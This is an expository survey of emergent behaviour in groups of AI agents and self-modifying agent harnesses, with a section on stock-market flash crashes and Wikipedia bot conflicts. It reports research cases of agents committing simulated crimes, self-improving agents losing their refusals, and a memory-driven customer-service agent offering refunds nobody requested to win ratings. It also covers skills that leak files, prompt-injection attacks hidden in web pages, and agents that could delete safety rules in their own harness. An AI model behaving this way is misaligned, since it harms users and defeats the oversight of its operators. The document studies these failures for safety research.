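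The bias came from how agents reacted to mixed experience. For example, agents that failed with M and then with Q went back to M 84.8% of the time, while agents that failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. Agents with no preference would return to their first letter equally often in both cases. Once M has a small lead, agents succeed with it more often and repeat it, until the whole population uses it.

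Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that this collective bias is not easy to deduce from isolated agents, which is true of the usual test, where the agent starts with an empty memory. But the 56.3% figure is the average of one agent's responses to the eight most likely histories, so someone who tested single agents with those histories could have predicted which letter would be favoured. The difficulty is the number of possible histories. With two letters and a memory of up to five games there are 1,365, which a tester could cover, but with ten letters there are more than ten billion.

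The researchers also tested how stable a convention was. They started with a population that agreed on one letter, then added committed agents that always chose the other. In similar experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% was enough to convert the rest. Among the language models, the threshold ranged from 2% (one agent in a population of 48) to 67%, a majority. The threshold was lower when the population had settled on the letter it was otherwise less likely to choose. Populations of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned that less likely letter even without any committed agents. The models at the two extremes can't be compared directly, because the 2% result came from a larger population whose agents remembered three games instead of five.

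### Discovery or recall

Language models' training data includes research on such games. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, therefore suspected that the agents were reproducing known results. They described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what it was, what a player should do after a success and how it would end. Most identified it as a coordination game and answered that repeating a successful choice was best. Somewhat fewer correctly predicted that play would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also objected that the simulation's code makes agents drop all other words after a match, so it is trivial that they repeat the matching word.

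Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that agreement within pairs does not explain agreement across a population. If one pair settles on F and another on J, and all four agents stick to what worked, the group stays divided. When they asked the models a further question, every answer described a game against a single opponent, whereas most of the literature on naming games concerns large populations. They also argued that a committed minority should fail against agents merely following the textbook strategy of keeping a successful convention.

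Barrie and Törnberg did not rerun the game, so they showed that recall is possible but not that it produced the results. Recall could well explain why the agents repeated a success, but it poorly explains why a population gave up a working convention by itself. Settling the dispute would do little to help an operator predict such a group. Under either explanation, the operator could foresee that the agents would agree, but would have to measure the particular model to find out which letter would win and how easily a minority could replace it.

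### Information that only the group has

Researchers often describe a successful team of agents as more than the sum of its parts. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that a good score does not establish such claims and that they need a direct test. Riedl (2025) had already developed such a test in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*.

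His groups consisted of ten GPT-4.1 agents that could not communicate. Each agent named a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Identical agents do badly at this game. If the target is 55 and all ten name 5, the total is 50. If all ten then name 6, it is 60, and the group can alternate between the two totals forever. To reach 55, the agents have to name different numbers, for example with five naming 5 and five naming 6.

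Riedl's test is based on synergy, which is information that several sources provide together but not separately. The words published by the servers North and South, which leaked a secret only when read together, are an extreme case. To look for synergy over time, let *V* be the group's error in one round (its total minus the target), *V*′ its error in the next, and *X*₁ to *X*ₙ the agents' individual guesses. Riedl calculates

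*S* = *I*(*V*; *V*′) − [*I*(*X*₁; *V*′) + … + *I*(*X*ₙ; *V*′)]

where *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If *S* is positive, the group's total predicts its next total better than all the separate predictions from its members added together. The measure can miss synergy, because it subtracts information that several members share more than once. Riedl therefore added a second test that looks at pairs of agents and does not need a group total.

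Short records inflate such measures because chance patterns resemble information. Riedl compared the real games with scrambled versions in which the effect should be absent. One scrambling mixed up which agent made which guess. Another shifted the agents' records in time, which kept each agent's own pattern but broke its alignment with the others. He also removed trends over time, corrected for the small samples and repeated the analysis with other estimators.

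He ran 200 groups under each of three prompts. The first gave only the rules, the second also gave each agent a persona, and the third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. When he pooled results from many groups, both tests detected synergy under every prompt. Individually, only about 3.5% of the games passed the first test at the 5% level, no more than chance would produce. The results are therefore evidence of synergy in groups of this kind in general, but an operator could not use the test to determine whether a particular group had it.

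Under the third prompt, agents took on more distinct and stable roles. The guesses of any three agents now helped to predict the group's next error, which they had not done under the other prompts, so coordination made the group easier to predict. The guesses of the best pair were as informative as those of all three, so an observer could have studied the agents two at a time. However, the groups did not solve the task significantly more often. Across all the games, synergy was associated with success only when agents also shared information that kept them aligned.

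Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Three showed similar signs of synergy, but the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept alternating between too high and too low. Agents based on Qwen3, a reasoning model, sometimes deliberated endlessly as they tried to reconcile a sensible individual strategy with feedback that depended on the other agents.

### Five simulated towns

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, gave up much of this control to study agents over a longer period. They built a simulated town with more than 40 locations and over 120 tools, connected it to real weather and news, and let its agents run it for 15 days. Agents had to keep up their energy to survive. They could make laws, distribute resources or punish one another if 70% of those voting agreed. Five copies of the town began with the same roles and rules. Four each used a single AI model for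 all ten agents, and the fifth used a mix of models.

The outcomes below come from *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) and Yetman's *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision* (2026). "Crimes" are acts the rules prohibited, such as theft, assault and arson.

| Model in the town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
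| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, all dead within a week |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0, all dead within four days |
| Mixed | A medium level | 3 |

Crime does not explain which towns survived. The Grok and Gemini towns each had about 46 crimes a day, but all the Grok agents died and all the Gemini agents lived. The GPT-5-mini agents were almost entirely peaceful, so their town would have scored well on a safety test that counted only violence, but they died because they neglected to keep themselves supplied.

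The mixed town is the most relevant to assembled systems. Claude agents committed no crimes when they lived only with each other, but they committed some in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues infer that an agent's alignment depends partly on the population around it, and that safety tests should therefore cover the whole deployed system. This is consistent with the naming game, in which interacting with others brought out a preference that an agent did not show alone.

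This evidence is much weaker than the evidence from the naming game, though, because Akkil and colleagues ran each town only once. Flint Ashery and colleagues ran most of their conditions 40 times, and the winning letter varied between runs of the same model, so a second Grok town might have survived. The live news and weather also make a run hard to repeat exactly, although an experimenter can switch them off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that early data could predict a town's fate, since the differences were visible within the first week. But two of the five towns had already died out by then, and testing the idea properly would require forecasting the outcome of new runs.

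The scaling study tested mixed groups in a more controlled way, but on a narrower question. On BrowseComp-Plus, a centralised team with a Gemini 2.5 Pro orchestrator and GPT-5 workers solved 17% of the tasks, 20 percentage points fewer than a centralised team of only the stronger model. Decentralised teams that mixed stronger and weaker models from the same company did about as well as unmixed teams. The effect of mixing components therefore depends on how the designer connects them.

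### Larger groups and newer models

Most of these experiments used between three and 24 agents, and adding more had different effects in different experiments. In the naming game, 200 agents reached agreement as quickly as 24. In the scaling study, the number of turns grew faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues' fitted trend implies about 157 turns for a team of ten, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. They tried teams of up to nine with two Gemini models, and the weaker model did best with seven. One difference is that each exchange in the naming game involved only two agents, whatever the population size, whereas members of a team have to keep track of the others' work.

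Models also change faster than researchers can study them. Anthropic withdrew Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2026, so Kim and colleagues could test only eight of their nine models on the last two benchmarks. Three of the five general findings they checked held for all three newer models: teams helped less when the single agent was already good, centralised or decentralised teams did best, and overhead hurt the performance of hybrid teams. A fourth finding, that independent teams do worse than a single agent, held for GPT-5.2 but not for the two Gemini models. The general patterns held up better than the exact numbers, as one would expect of coarse-grained predictions.

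The agents' components stayed fixed during nearly all of these runs, so researchers could identify causes. The exception was Emergence World, where agents could write new tools and vote to add them to the town. In deployed systems, owners replace models and tools while the agents are working, and some agents rewrite parts of their own harness.

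## Experiments with agent systems that change their own components

An agent can improve without any change to its underlying model. It can write notes to its memory, revise its standing instructions, save a procedure that worked as a reusable skill, or build a new tool. Because these changes are in the harness, they persist and affect later tasks. Researchers call this harness evolution. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such lasting changes from local improvement, in which an agent corrects its work during one task and keeps nothing. The paper uses the term "recursive development" for systems that also change how they generate or choose future updates.

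### An agent that rewrites its own code

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will be beneficial. Nobody can prove this about most changes to a real AI agent, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with testing. They started with one simple coding agent, which could run commands and edit whole files. Its model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never changed. Each of 80 rounds had four steps:

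1. The program picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. Following a fixed procedure, the parent analyses its own test logs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The program tests the new agent on coding tasks.
4. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

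On SWE-bench, the first agent solved 20.0% of the tasks and the best later agent solved 50.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves a more precise editing tool and a routine that made several attempts at a task and chose the best.

Arthur and Polak's circuit program kept only circuits that beat existing ones, whereas this archive also kept agents that had become worse. Twice in the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent, a new version scored below its parent, but its descendants later beat all their predecessors. Without the archive, one bad edit made later progress harder. Progress soon slowed when the original agent did all the editing, so the improved agents were apparently better at making improvements. The best harness also worked with a model it had not evolved with, raising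 Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5%.

### What the 2026 systems added

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its procedure for proposing features. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure part of the code that the agent can edit, and tested the new system on tasks outside programming. On predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, the median test score over five runs rose from 0 to 0.710. The first agent scored 0 because it answered in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the right one. On designing the reward signals that teach a simulated robot to move, the median rose from 0.060 to 0.372. A Darwin Gödel Machine adapted to these tasks by hand scored 0.590 and 0.348, which was not significantly worse.

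A transfer test provides better evidence for recursive improvement. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took the part of the program that modifies agents, after it had developed on tasks involving papers and robots, and used it to produce agents that grade mathematical proofs. It made substantial progress, while the original version made almost none. They state that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating or unbounded improvement.

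Other systems differ in when the editing happens and who does it. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which builds new tools while working on a task. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026), a single model solved tasks and then rewrote the harness it was running on, which started at 49 lines of code. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the harness grew to 430 lines in five rounds. Its score on tasks kept out of the process rose by about 5 percentage points, to roughly the level of Codex, the harness that OpenAI's engineers built.

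On five benchmarks not used in the evolution, scores rose by about 12.5 points on average. Most of this gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, where the score rose from 34% to 90%. The original harness passed search results to the model in full, and long results exceeded the model's input limit and ended the run. The new harness truncated them. This was a real improvement, but it fixed a defect in a deliberately minimal starting harness.

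Other gains may be smaller than they look. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) reports that, given the same budget, harness evolution did no better on Terminal-Bench than test-time scaling, which means spending more computation on each task, for instance on extra attempts. The multiple attempts in the Darwin Gödel Machine are a form of test-time scaling, so extra computation may explain part of its gain. In *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026), the gain on new tasks was smaller than the gain on the tasks used for the search in 14 of 16 settings, even when the researchers chose the harness using separate validation tasks. Anyone forecasting how much a self-editing agent will improve therefore needs scores on tasks it did not learn from.

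### Repairs that cause new faults

Xu's system accepted any new harness that stayed within a limit on added lines and could complete a trial run, without checking whether it scored better than the old one. In a later stage, GPT-5.6 Sol added a rule that made one category of tasks in GAIA2, one of the original five benchmarks, impossible to complete. The GAIA2 score fell from 47% to 38%. Xu had included 20 previously solved tasks in each round to guard against such damage, but that round's 20 happened to include none from the affected category.

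A smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did worse. It added a rule that deleted older messages when a conversation grew too long. In tasks with a simulated user, the deleted messages could include the user's request, so the agent kept inspecting its surroundings without a request to act on, and its runs became longer. When Luna reviewed the logs, it attributed the long runs to useless repetition and kept even less of the conversation. Over three updates, it cut the retained history from 480,000 characters to 48,000. The share of runs that timed out rose from 6% to 31%, and the average score ended 9.2 points below that of the original 49 lines.

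This is positive feedback, as in the booksellers' spiral, but here the cause was an agent's mistaken diagnosis rather than two fixed multipliers. Each edit was a plausible response to the logs but made the next logs look worse.

### Misevolution

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, asked whether agents that improve themselves also become less safe. They use "misevolution" for self-improvement that departs from its designers' intentions and leads to undesirable or harmful results. They tested four routes to misevolution, the first of which involves retraining the model.

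| What changes | How they tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Models trained on tasks that they had generated themselves | Safety scores fell for every model |
| Memory | A coding agent saved strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repair | Refusals of harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and harmful successes rose from 0.6% to 20.6% |
| Tools | Agents built a tool for a harmless task, then met a similar task with a hidden security risk | On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely |
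| Workflow | A program spent 20 rounds optimising an agent's sequence of steps on ordinary coding problems | Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and harmful successes rose from 54.4% to 83.1% |

The memory and workflow results are the most informative because they compare the same system before and after it learned from ordinary programming work. The optimised workflow looked harmless: it made three independent attempts at a task, and a final step chose the best. When the request was harmful, however, that step tended to choose the most detailed answer. In one case it chose a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed a message. The step that improved useful answers therefore also made harmful answers more effective, although nobody had designed it to.

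The tool results are weaker evidence about self-improvement, because the table gives no earlier figure to compare with the 65.5%. In a second tool test, agents examined software projects in which the researchers had hidden malicious code. Even the best model refused only 7.28% of these projects. This test mostly measures how well a model inspects unfamiliar code. When the researchers told the same model to assess safety first, it refused 69.0%.

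Shao and colleagues also gave seven leading models hand-written memories of past work. In one scenario, a customer-service agent whose memories showed that refunds had earned high ratings began offering refunds that nobody had requested. Without memories, none of the models acted unsafely in these scenarios. Telling agents to treat memories as references instead of rules reduced the average unsafe rate from 71.8% to 51.4%.

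*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the memory and tool tests on 11 newer models. Misleading memories raised GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe responses in the customer-service cases from 0% to 100%, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any of the four fields tested. There were only 40 cases in all, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Agents reused tools unsafely in 24% to 56% of cases, depending on the model, and adopted 82% to 95% of the malicious projects. A safety reminder cut Gemini 3 Pro's adoption rate from 95% to under 3% but barely changed the rate for some other models. An owner therefore can't use one model's results to predict how another will respond to the same memories or the same reminder.

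Self-modification did not always reduce safety. Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could rewrite the file that holds their core instructions. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tried 30 attacks that hid instructions in web pages. The attacks succeeded less often than before with every model, and with Qwen3-32B the rate fell from 53% to 33%. A likely reason is that 34 of the 100 most popular posts on Moltbook discussed safety. For two of the models the improvement was only one attack out of 30, so the result is better evidence that safety need not decline than that it improves.

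What an agent learns from can also make it less safe. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, combined four agents with several methods of saving skills and mixed malicious tasks with harmless ones. In their example, a user asks an agent to write a script that sends local settings files to an outside address, and to save it as the team's standard. When someone later asks only for the standard scripts, the agent installs one that leaks the settings.

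All 21 combinations of agent and method saved unsafe skills, and 15 carried harm into a later session with only harmless tasks. The researchers erased everything except the skill library between tasks and had checked that an agent without the library handled the harmless tasks safely, which suggests that the saved skills caused the harm. But half of the tasks the agents learned from were malicious, so the result does not show how often this would happen in ordinary use. Success on harmless tasks also rose in 15 combinations during learning, so an owner who checked only that measure would often have approved the change.

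### Two updates that are unsafe together

An inspector could in principle have found the fault in Mao and colleagues' experiment by reading the saved skill. In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for failures in which no single update is at fault.

Their introductory example has a rule that everyone on an authorisation list may use the listed bank accounts. One update changes the prompt by adding Bob to the authorisation list. A separate update changes the memory by adding an account called BoA. There are four configurations to compare:

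| | BoA is not listed | Memory update adds BoA |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob is not authorised** | Safe | Safe, because Bob cannot use any account |
| **Prompt update authorises Bob** | Safe, because BoA is not available | Unsafe, because Bob can use BoA |

Presumably, whoever authorised Bob was thinking only of the existing accounts, and whoever added BoA was thinking of the people already on the list. The danger arises only when both updates are made, as with the AND-dependencies in Spera's theorem about safe components.

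The experiment applied the same four-way comparison to updates that existing methods of harness evolution had produced. The researchers did not write malicious updates or plant attacks. A case was eligible only if the original harness was safe and each update, on its own, was safe and still let the agent do its task, because otherwise a failure with both updates might have come from just one of them. An eligible case counted as a compositional failure if the agent broke a safety rule only with both updates in place and the record of its actions confirmed that the combination was responsible.

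They then tested sets of three updates in the same way. Each set has eight configurations: the original harness, three single updates, three pairs and all three together. A set qualified only if the first seven configurations were all safe and useful. The researchers left Agent-SafetyBench out of this test because only nine sets qualified.

| Benchmark | Failures with two updates | Failures with three updates |
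|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking) | 22 of 157 eligible cases (14.0%) | 15 of 138 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | Not tested |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |

A tester who checked every update alone and every pair of updates would have missed the 18 three-way failures. Such failures had been a theoretical possibility, and the experiment produced them with updates that nobody had designed to cause harm.

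The rates are much harder to interpret. All the AgentDojo cases used variants of a single banking task, calculating a refund. The researchers tested 60 variants with ten pairs of updates each, which made 600 cases. Every pair combined the same tool update with either a memory update or one of nine prompt updates. The 22 failures therefore all involve one tool and are far from independent. Agent Security Bench covered 47 tasks for ten agents, in fields such as law, medicine and finance. The researchers also screened its 235 sets of updates and removed 61 before the comparison began. Agent-SafetyBench had only 11 eligible cases, so one failure more or less would change its rate by nine percentage points. Zhang, Liu and colleagues write that their aim was "not to estimate the prevalence" of these failures in any deployed system.

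On AgentDojo, 443 of the 600 cases were ineligible because the original harness was unsafe or because one of the updates was unsafe or unhelpful by itself. Ordinary tests of single updates would have caught these problems, which outnumber the 22 compositional failures by about 20 to 1.

Another limit is that every agent ran on one model, Qwen3-32B. An unsafe combination makes a harmful action possible, but the model still has to take it. Another model might first check whether Bob should have access to BoA, or might use a new tool more readily than Qwen3-32B did. Since GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reacted in opposite ways to the same misleading memories, the rates for other models could be much higher or lower. The experiment shows that testing updates separately can miss real failures, but its results can't be used to predict how many a different agent would have.

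### The cost of testing every combination

An owner could try to test all the combinations in advance. Zhang, Liu and colleagues group the parts of a harness into three types: memory, prompts and skills, and tools. Suppose there are *n* stored items of each type, and a combination contains at most one of each. There are three ways to choose two types, each giving *n*² pairs, and there are *n*³ sets of three, so the number of combinations is

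3*n*² + *n*³

With *n* = 10 this is 300 + 1,000 = 1,300. With *n* = 100 it is 30,000 + 1,000,000 = 1,030,000. At one minute per test, testing the smaller harness would take less than a day and testing the larger one almost two years. Adding one item to the larger harness creates 10,200 new combinations, which would take another week to test, and an agent may save a new memory after every task. These figures assume a single test request and leave out combinations of several items of the same type, such as two memories.

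Most of these combinations may never be used. Zhang, Liu and colleagues therefore built a monitor that predicts which items could interact and checks a combination only when the agent is about to act on it. With the monitor, failures remained in 2 of the 157 eligible AgentDojo cases, none of the 11 and 1 of the 1,243. It checked between a fifth and a third of the agent's actions.

### How long a test result stays valid

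A safety test covers the system as it was when tested. After an update, the result still applies only if the update changed nothing relevant to it. This is also true when a supplier releases a new version of a library, but an agent that learns from its work can change itself many times a day without anyone deciding to release the changes.

How well past tests predict the next version depends on how the system changes. When Shao and colleagues measured the safety of self-training models every 10 steps for 200 steps, it declined gradually, so someone watching the trend could have projected it forward. In contrast, the safety of a simulated customer-service agent that learned through memory was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. According to its logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with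 success. Earlier tests gave no sign of this, but anyone who knew that the agent learned from customers' ratings could have predicted that it might become too generous, though not in which round.

A test of the complete new version can still miss a dangerous combination if no test request uses the relevant items together. In Zhang, Liu and colleagues' comparison, a method that re-tested the whole harness after each update still left 6 of the 22 AgentDojo failures. Gong and colleagues propose assessing each accepted update and the whole sequence of versions, as well as the current version, and tracking what other systems inherit from it. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) recommends making updates reversible, which would let an owner return to the last version that passed its tests.

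Some predictions can remain valid through any number of updates if they depend on parts that the agent cannot change. Xu recommends keeping safeguards outside the harness because an agent that can edit its harness might delete a safety rule written there. For example, if an agent runs in an isolated environment with no connection to a payment system, no later version of its harness can make a payment while the isolation holds.

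## Statistical studies of markets, online bots and computing services

Experiments show what groups of programs can do. To find out how often they do it in systems that people rely on, researchers count events such as trades, edits and posts in the records these systems routinely keep. The records can cover millions of actions over many years, but they seldom give the reason for an action. Researchers have therefore drawn opposite conclusions from very similar records, first about stock prices and then about Wikipedia.

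### Price jumps in under two seconds

In September 2013 the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues published a study of 18,520 sudden price jumps in US stocks between 2006 and 2011, at least a dozen per trading day. They counted a jump when a stock's price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds. This definition came from Nanex, a firm that had analysed market data after the stock market crash of May 2010.

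Johnson and colleagues proposed that markets behave differently at time scales below one second, where people are too slow to take part. A university announcement, ScienceBlog's *Too fast for humans*, called the result an "ultrafast machine ecology". *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) summarises the theory as an abrupt switch from a mixed phase of people and machines to an all-machine phase. The phase depends on how diverse the traders are and how much information they process. Roughly, if many programs follow only a few strategies, many may sell at once, with too few buyers to balance them. The jumps would then be emergent behaviour, like the booksellers' spiral but thousands of times faster.

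However, the definition describes the path of the price, and several mechanisms can produce the same path. Suppose buyers have offered to buy 100 shares at $50.00, another 100 at $49.95, and so on in steps of five cents. A single order to sell 1,100 shares would use up eleven of these offers. The exchange would record eleven trades, and the price would fall ten times in a row to $49.50, a drop of 1%. Eleven programs that each sold 100 shares in reaction to the previous sale could produce the same list of trades.

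The buyers' offers can distinguish the two cases. The single large order lowers the best remaining offer from $50.00 to $49.45 in one step, while the eleven small orders lower it five cents at a time. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, applied this test to 5,529 events from 2007 and 2008, with a time limit of two seconds. One order moved the best offer by at least 0.5% in 57% of the falls and 60% of the rises, and by more than the whole 0.8% in 40% of the falls and 45% of the rises. A person could have sent such an order, so Braun and colleagues concluded that their analysis did not support the all-machine explanation.

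Braun and colleagues' result weakens that explanation but does not refute it, because about 40% of the events had no such dominant order, and a program can send a large order too. Their timestamps were also accurate only to one second, and they recommended repeating the analysis with finer ones.

Golub and colleagues traced many of the jumps to a trading rule. US regulations protect the best price on display at each exchange, so traders cannot ignore it and deal at a worse price elsewhere. The rules do not protect the second-best price. With an "intermarket sweep order", a trader sends small orders to take all the protected prices and, at the same moment, sends the rest to a single exchange. The rest uses up that exchange's offers at worse and worse prices, even if other exchanges have better offers next in line. On 7 October 2008, for example, 58 trades cut the price of Goldman Sachs shares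 by 1.6% in less than 400 milliseconds. The last 57 were sweep trades, and the price recovered immediately.

Golub and colleagues found 5,140 jumps in four volatile months. They attributed 67.9% to sweep orders and 4.6% to exchanges' automatic forwarding of orders, and could not classify the other 27.5%. They had picked the months with the most jumps, so these percentages may differ in quieter times. They suspected that fast trading programs had sent the sweep orders, because ordinary investors cannot use them. A jump caused by a sweep order would still be emergent in the plain sense, since it takes a large order, several exchanges and a rule that covers only the best prices. But anyone who knows the rule can predict what such an order will do without a theory of how programs react to one another.

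Later data did not settle how much machine speed matters. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, counted jumps in 100 heavily traded stocks in 2014 and in 2021. The table compares their counts with those of Braun and colleagues, using the two-second limit throughout.

| Period | Stocks | Jumps | Jumps per stock per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2008 | 478 | 5,529 | 5.8 |
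| 2014 | 100 | 585 | 5.9 |
| 2021 | 100 | 1,564 | 15.6 |

Much of the 2021 figure comes from American Airlines shares, which jumped 444 times on 28 January during a short squeeze, when traders who had bet on falling prices rushed to buy shares back. Without those jumps the rate would be about 11, still nearly double that of 2014. The samples of stocks also differ, so the table gives only a rough idea of the trend.

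Henrichs and colleagues found that most jumps came just after the main trading session opened or closed, when few offers are available, and that the gap between buyers' and sellers' best prices usually widened beforehand. The pattern was similar in all the years they compared, although programs had almost completely replaced human traders by 2021. They therefore think that most jumps result from brief shortages of offers, whether the traders are people or programs.

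But a shortage of offers could itself be emergent if many programs cancel their offers in response to one another. In 38% of the jumps that Golub and colleagues studied, traders had cancelled the best offers before the public data feed could show they were gone. In *High-Frequency Traders and Flash Events*, Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) studied how fast traders behaved around such jumps in 74 Nasdaq stocks and called their behaviour "ambiguous". Counts show that the jumps are common, but their causes remain uncertain because public records of trades and prices do not show which program reacted to what.

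### Bots that undo each other's edits

Wikipedia keeps a much more complete record. Anyone can see who made each edit, what it changed and, usually, a short note explaining it. Many of the editors are bots, programs that handle repetitive jobs such as correcting links. In *Even Good Bots Fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016; published in *PLoS ONE* in 2017) studied how often bots in 13 language editions undid each other's edits during Wikipedia's first ten years.

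Tsvetkova and colleagues counted reverts on Wikipedia, which are edits that undo someone else's change by restoring an earlier version of the page. On English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times in ten years, while the average human editor reverted other people three times. Some pairs of bots went on reverting each other for years. The researchers described these exchanges as "fights" and concluded that bots interact "as unpredictably and as inefficiently as the humans".

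The comparison is less dramatic when reverts are measured as a share of edits, because bots edit far more than people do. Reverts of other bots made up only 0.2% of bots' edits on English Wikipedia, while the corresponding figure for people was 7.9%. Most of the reverts came from bots that maintained links between language editions. Wikipedia moved those links to a central database in 2013, and Tsvetkova and colleagues believed that this had stopped the conflict.

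Few of these qualifications reached the public. Taha Yasseri, who co-wrote the study, called even good robots "scarily unpredictable" in the title of an article about it, *Never mind killer robots* (Yasseri, 2017). He went on from the bots to discuss self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, and argued that unpredictability grows exponentially as a system gains members. The count of reverts does not support that claim, because nobody had tried and failed to predict the bots' behaviour.

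Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, repeated the study with seven language editions and data up to 2016. Both had edited Wikipedia for over ten years and had worked for the foundation that runs it. They read the bots' notes, their owners' applications for approval and the discussions around them. One of the "fights" that the earlier study's authors had mentioned to journalists involved two bots, Xqbot and DarknessBot, and a page about relations between Japan and the United States. It went as follows:

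1. A page with a hyphen in its title automatically sent readers to the article itself, whose title had a dash.
2. In February 2009 an editor renamed the article by adding spaces around the dash. The hyphen page now sent readers to the old title, which sent them on to the new one.
3. Xqbot, which repairs such double redirects, pointed the hyphen page directly at the new title.
4. Months later, another editor removed the spaces again, which created a new double redirect.
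5. DarknessBot repaired it by pointing the hyphen page at the title without spaces.

The last step counts as a revert because it restored the text from before Xqbot's edit. But the bots were doing the same job with the same code, after two people had disagreed about a title.

The two studies also measured retaliation differently. Tsvetkova and colleagues found that in 46% of the pairs of bots on English Wikipedia, each bot had reverted the other at least once. Geiger and Halfaker looked at single articles and found that 93% of reverts there drew no revert in return. Both figures can be right, because two bots can revert each other on different articles without either responding to the other. For example, Xqbot might undo an edit by DarknessBot on one article in March, and DarknessBot might undo an edit by Xqbot on another in May. Two bots that maintain thousands of pages will build up a long,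 balanced series of such reverts, which looks like a feud when plotted over time.

Geiger and Halfaker collected 561,936 reverts between bots on articles across the seven editions. Of these, 95.8% were repairs to redirects or to links between languages. They estimated that at most 4%, and probably about 0.5%, were real conflicts, in which the bots' instructions opposed each other. Reverts between bots made up 0.5% to 1% of all bot edits, so the lower estimate implies roughly one conflicting edit in every 20,000 to 40,000 bot edits.

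The estimate depends partly on the notes that bots attach to their edits, which describe what the owner intended. In July 2016 a faulty bot called CyberBot II deleted parts of references in edits it labelled as rescuing sources. Another bot, AnomieBOT, kept repairing the damage, and the two reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages. Geiger and Halfaker checked random samples of the actual changes to catch such cases. Their data also include the routine mass removal of old language links in 2013, which the earlier study did not cover. The share of conflicts between 2001 and 2010 could therefore have been somewhat higher.

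Some of the real conflicts were compositional failures. FrescoBot shortened links that gave the same name twice, while Mathbot rebuilt its lists of mathematicians every day with the longer links. Each bot worked properly alone, but together they exchanged 41 reverts on one page between April 2010 and October 2012. Anybody who compared the two sets of instructions could have predicted the conflict, but it was harmless and went unnoticed for over two years. Mathbot's owner fixed the problem after somebody pointed it out.

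### What the posts on Moltbook show

Moltbook, the social network where Liu and colleagues let agents rewrite their own instructions, provides a similar record of AI agents. These agents can write anything, not just repair links, and have posted, commented and voted there since it launched in January 2026.

The samples are very large. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 agents for a month. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) covers more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments made by about 185,000 active agents in the first eight months. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports over two million registered agents, but most of them probably did very little, so registrations are a poor guide to the size of the community.

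A few accounts or posts on Moltbook receive most of the activity or attention. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) notes that earlier studies had found the same heavy-tailed distributions there as in human communities. The eight-month study also found many of the statistical regularities of human social media, along with some patterns that appear to be unique to agents.

Uneven activity is weak evidence of social behaviour, because it can arise without any interaction. Suppose 10 owners set their agents to post every five minutes and 990 owners set theirs to post once a day. The 10 agents will write 2,880 of the day's 3,870 posts, or 74%, even if no agent reads anything. To establish social behaviour, a tester would need to show that one agent's actions change what others do later.

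Feng and colleagues found that agents on Moltbook responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced those norms in other communities. These norms resemble the conventions that emerged in laboratory naming games, but in those games the experimenters controlled what each agent had seen. Agents in one Moltbook community may write alike because they influence each other, because they run on the same model, or because their owners gave them similar instructions. They may also be imitating the human forums in their training data.

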